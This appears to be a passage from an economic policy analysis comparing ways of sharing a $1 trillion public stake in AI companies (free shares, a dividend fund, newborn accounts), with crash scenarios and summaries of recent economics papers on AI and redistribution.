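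Equal free shares are worth $2,941 each, or nearly $12,000 for a family of four. The poorer half of the population would receive about $500 billion, which would roughly double the shares and funds it owns now. Owners could sell at once, as many Russians did with their vouchers. After 18 years, about 65 million people would have been born too late to get a share.

A permanent fund that pays out 4% distributes $40 billion a year, or $118 a person. Because it earns 5%, it also grows by 1% a year, so the payment would reach about $141 after 18 years if the population stayed the same.

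The same $40 billion divided among newborns gives each baby $11,111, which grows to about $26,700 by age 18. That is around four times what Connecticut's baby bonds are likely to be worth at that age. But nobody could spend any of it for 18 years, and a 40-year-old who lost a job to AI would never receive anything.

| | Discounted sale | Free shares | Dividend fund | Newborn accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
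| Who gains | 53 million buyers, about $3,700 each | 340 million people, $2,941 each | 340 million people, $118 a year each | 3.6 million babies a year, $11,111 each |
| Who gets nothing | 287 million people, unless the state shares out the proceeds | Everyone born later | Nobody | Everyone already born |
| When the money arrives | When the buyer sells | When the owner sells | Every year | 18 years after birth |
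| What is left for people born later | $800 billion, if the state saves it | Whatever they inherit | The whole fund, growing 1% a year | The whole fund, growing 1% a year |

The $2,941 free share and the $118 dividend are closer in value than they look. For a baby born today who lives to 80, the future dividends are worth about $2,800 now, assuming the money could otherwise earn 5%. For a 60-year-old who lives another 22 years, they are worth about $1,700. The 60-year-old would do better with the free share, and the $1,250 difference helps pay dividends to people who are not yet born and cannot vote. That makes a permanent fund harder to sell to older voters.

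None of these uses directs money to people who lose their jobs. If AI displaced 5 million workers, $40 billion a year would give each of them $8,000.

### A 60% fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq index fell 78% after the internet boom ended in 2000, so a 60% fall in AI shares is plausible. Such a fall could also lower the share prices of companies that have little to do with AI, so owning the whole world market might not protect the fund.

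Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates what would happen to Norway's fund if AI investment failed to raise productivity. The scenario assumes that investors expect slower growth, demand a higher return for holding shares, and sell shares in other companies too. Central banks respond by cutting interest rates, which raises bond prices. Based on the fund's holdings at the end of 2025, its shares would fall 53% and its bonds would gain 10%. The fund as a whole, with about 70% of its money in shares, would lose 35%.

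The table applies these estimates to the $1 trillion. In it, the fall comes just after the government sells the shares, gives them away or opens the fund.

| | Before the fall | AI shares only, down 60% | World shares, down 53% | World shares and bonds, down 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $1 trillion | $400 billion | $470 billion | $650 billion |
| Shares a buyer paid $15,000 for | $18,700 | $7,500 | $8,800 | $12,200 |
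| Free share | $2,941 | $1,176 | $1,382 | $1,912 |
| Yearly dividend | $118 | $47 | $55 | $76 |
| Deposit for each new baby | $11,111 | $4,444 | $5,222 | $7,222 |
| Value of that deposit at 18 | $26,700 | $10,700 | $12,600 | $17,400 |

The same people as before get nothing, and less remains for later generations because the fund has shrunk. The sale is the exception, since the government has already collected its $800 billion. The buyers bear the loss, and even with the discount they lose half of what they paid.

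Among children who already have accounts, those close to 18 are the most exposed. If the 60% fall came just before a child's 18th birthday, an account worth $26,700 would drop to $10,700 with no time to recover. Moving each account gradually into bonds as the child got older would reduce that risk.

The dividend fund would have to grow to two and a half times its current size to regain its old value. If it kept earning 5%, that would take about 92 years while paying out 4%, or about 19 years if it stopped paying out.

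Averaging the fund's value over five years, as Alaska does, keeps dividends higher after a fall but uses up more of the fund. The first dividend after the fall would be $104 instead of $47, but it would take 8.8% of what was left. Over five years the fund would pay out about $128 billion instead of $80 billion, before counting any returns. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, has warned of this kind of pressure in a depression, when the market might need a decade to recover while tax revenue fell and the cost of unemployment benefits rose, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*.

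### What diversification protects against

In the scenario above, swapping AI shares for world shares raises the dividend only from $47 to $55. Bonds provide most of the protection. But the scenario is deliberately extreme, and some technology crashes have done much less damage to other companies. Norges Bank Investment Management also calculated that the shares it now holds would have lost 14.3% and 20.6% in two phases of the crash that followed the internet boom, or about 32% together. A fall of that size would leave a dividend of $80. The Next Web (2026) reported that Norway's fund lost only 1.9% in the first quarter of 2026, when falls in large US technology companies gave the American market its worst quarter since 2022.

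A world fund is still partly a bet on AI. Tangen has said that much of the value of Norway's fund is in AI stocks, according to IPE. Owning companies everywhere also gives little protection against a breakdown in world trade. Norges Bank Investment Management estimates in *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* that such a breakdown could reduce the fund's value by 30% to 40%.

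Bonds usually return less than shares, so a fund with 30% in bonds might earn less than 5% a year and have to pay out less than 4%. Norway bases its guideline on an assumed return of 3%.

### Why AI shares work as insurance against job loss

A worker whose job AI could replace stands to lose if AI succeeds. AI shares pay off in that case, so owning some reduces the worker's risk. If AI replaced many workers and AI shares rose fivefold, the dividend from a fund that owns only AI shares would rise from $118 to $588. If AI companies made up a fifth of a world fund and its other shares stayed flat, its dividend would rise only to $212. Many of those other companies might be losing business to AI, which is a good reason for a worker to want the AI shares.

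If the boom fails because AI is less useful than investors hoped, the AI-only dividend drops to $47, but most people keep their jobs. Their loss of $71 a year is a reasonable price for insurance they turned out not to need.

But this insurance could fail just when workers need it. AI might replace them while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. A crash in AI shares might cause a recession, so that people lose their jobs and their dividend together. The fund might also not own shares in the winning company. Even if the dividend is paid, $588 replaces only about 1% of a lost $60,000 salary.

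*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how much investors would pay for this kind of protection. Andrew Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline. He warns that a separate result, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as written.

In the model, a typical household faces a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises the economy's output by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. Households dislike risk and can buy only listed shares, not founders' stakes or shares in private companies.

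In Chen's example, if the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, investors pay 26.5 times the yearly dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. If the chance is 0.5%, they pay 15.5 and 11.1 times. Chen chose these inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the results are not evidence that real AI share prices include an insurance premium. If real prices do include one, citizens who buy AI shares are paying for the insurance in advance and will earn poor returns if the leap never comes. A government that takes shares without paying for them gives citizens the same protection at the existing owners' expense. It could also take shares in private companies such as OpenAI, which most households cannot buy.

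Chen's model also supports waiting. Suppose the leap multiplies output tenfold but the household's share falls so far that it consumes half as much as before. If the government then taxes AI owners at 30% and wastes more than a quarter of the money, the household still consumes 3.5 times as much as it did originally. An economy that rich would not need a fund built in advance if the government could still tax the owners, so a public stake is useful mainly to people who doubt that the government will be able to.

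### Universal basic capital when wages matter less

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare universal basic capital with cash payments and various taxes. They assume that all production needs two things that cannot replace each other: physical capital, such as machines, computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can do. Ownership of physical capital is much more unequal than the ability to work. Unless policy changes, both kinds of inequality stay as they are.

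If AI remains a tool or can automate only some essential tasks, human work stays scarce and wages remain a substantial share of national income. If AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes abundant and physical capital becomes the limit on production. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%, and a person's income depends almost entirely on how much capital they own.

Ownership matters more as capital's share of national income rises. Someone with an average wage and no capital has 60% of the average income when 40% of national income goes to capital, and 10% when 90% does. If everyone had an equal share in a tenth of the country's capital, that share would add 4 percentage points in the first case and 9 in the second. If average income also tripled between the two cases, this person's income would halve without the stake and fall by only about a tenth with it.

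Growiec and colleagues also find that a tax on capital, paid out as a basic income, can spread income just as evenly. But the tax leaves ownership unchanged, so the owners still have a reason to move capital abroad, hide it or lobby for a smaller payment. Growiec and colleagues call this last point speculative. Their model leaves out how people save and how companies compete, so it shows whether each policy raises or lowers inequality but not by how much.

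Some argue that universal basic capital keeps working only if people cannot transfer their holdings or accumulate other people's. By that standard, discounted sales and free shares would lose their effect as owners sold. The dividend fund would meet the condition permanently, but the newborn accounts only until the owner turned 18. A ban on sales would probably also need a ban on borrowing against future payments, a restriction that Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* suggests for a basic income.

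The stake would also have to be much larger than $1 trillion, which is less than 2% of the shares and funds that American households own outside retirement accounts. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) calculates how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11% of national output, assuming that AI creates no new jobs. If the public received 15% of the profits from AI capital, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. Raising the public's portion to about a third would halve that requirement. In the United States, 11% of output is roughly $3.5 trillion a year, nearly 90 times what the $1 trillion fund would pay.

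### How much to pay out now

A 4% payout protects future generations, but they might be much richer than people are today. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers an extreme future in which AI systems own all the capital and people live on a tax on it. If people value a dollar next year at 96 cents today, the best yearly tax is 4% of the capital left after the AI systems have spent what they want. But if AI capital returns 20% a year and people prefer to keep their consumption fairly even over time, the best rate rises to about 11%, because people can take more now while the capital still grows by about 7% a year. This is a reason to raise the payout if AI succeeds, and a reason not to reserve all the money for newborns.

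Korinek and Lockwood also see public ownership as insurance for the government's budget. Most tax revenue comes from wages, so it would fall as AI replaced workers, while income from AI shares would probably rise.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares paying the money out with saving it. It simulates 2,000 households in a country that buys its AI from a foreign company, much as Britain does. Each year the company charges licence fees worth about 13% of the country's output and uses the money to buy shares in local businesses. The size of the fees is assumed, not estimated.

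In one version the country taxes the licence fees at 30% and divides the money equally among residents. In the other it taxes the value AI produces at 10% and the state keeps the money. The wealth inequality figures use a scale from 0, when every household owns the same amount, to 1, when one household owns everything.

| | No tax | 30% tax, paid out | 10% tax, saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, as a share of output | 0% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
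| Wealth inequality among households | 0.544 | 0.506 | 0.535 |
| State's net wealth, in years of output | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Local capital owned abroad | 69% | 40% | 51% |

Wossnig concludes that paying the money out reduces inequality more, while saving it builds public wealth. But the inequality figures count only what households own. If we credit each resident with an equal share of the state's wealth, and assume household wealth is five times yearly output in both cases, inequality is about 0.43 when the money is paid out and 0.34 when it is saved. The ranking therefore depends on whether a share of a public fund counts as wealth when nobody can sell it.

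The comparison is also not a clean test, because the two taxes differ in both type and rate. Wossnig did not repeat it for a country like the United States, where the AI owners live. When profits stay in the country in the simulation, inequality rises to about 0.60 without a new tax, because they go to people who already own shares.

The economic models also differ on which companies will earn the profits. Growiec and colleagues expect the income to go eventually to the owners of computers and robots. In Wossnig's simulation, competition removes most of the profit from machines, and the owners of AI models keep the lasting gains. A fund that owned only AI model developers would do well in Wossnig's simulation but badly if Growiec and colleagues are right.

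Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, design a fund that would combine saving with several kinds of payment. Companies would pay a tax on the value produced by their AI and robots, at a higher rate if they replaced workers and a lower one if they retrained them. Companies that received large public grants or contracts would also hand over 1% to 5% of their shares. The fund's returns would pay for a dividend for every citizen, support for displaced workers, education and public services. Syed and colleagues report that simulations showed lower poverty and steadier tax revenue, but publish no figures.

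In the example, a delivery company replaces 70 of its 100 workers with AI and robots. The company produces $1 million of value a month, of which $550,000 is credited to the machines, though this split would be very hard to make in practice. Subtracting $50,000 of costs leaves $500,000, which is taxed at 12.6%. Of the resulting $63,000, $37,800 goes into the fund and the rest lowers payroll taxes for the remaining workers.

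Over a year the company adds about $454,000 to the fund. Paid directly to the 70 displaced workers, that would be $6,480 each. If the fund saved it and paid out 4%, each worker would get only $259 from the first year's contributions. With the same contribution every year and a 5% return, the yearly payout would take about 22 years to reach $6,480 each. Saving the money would suit a worker's children, but a 50-year-old driver would be past 70 by then.
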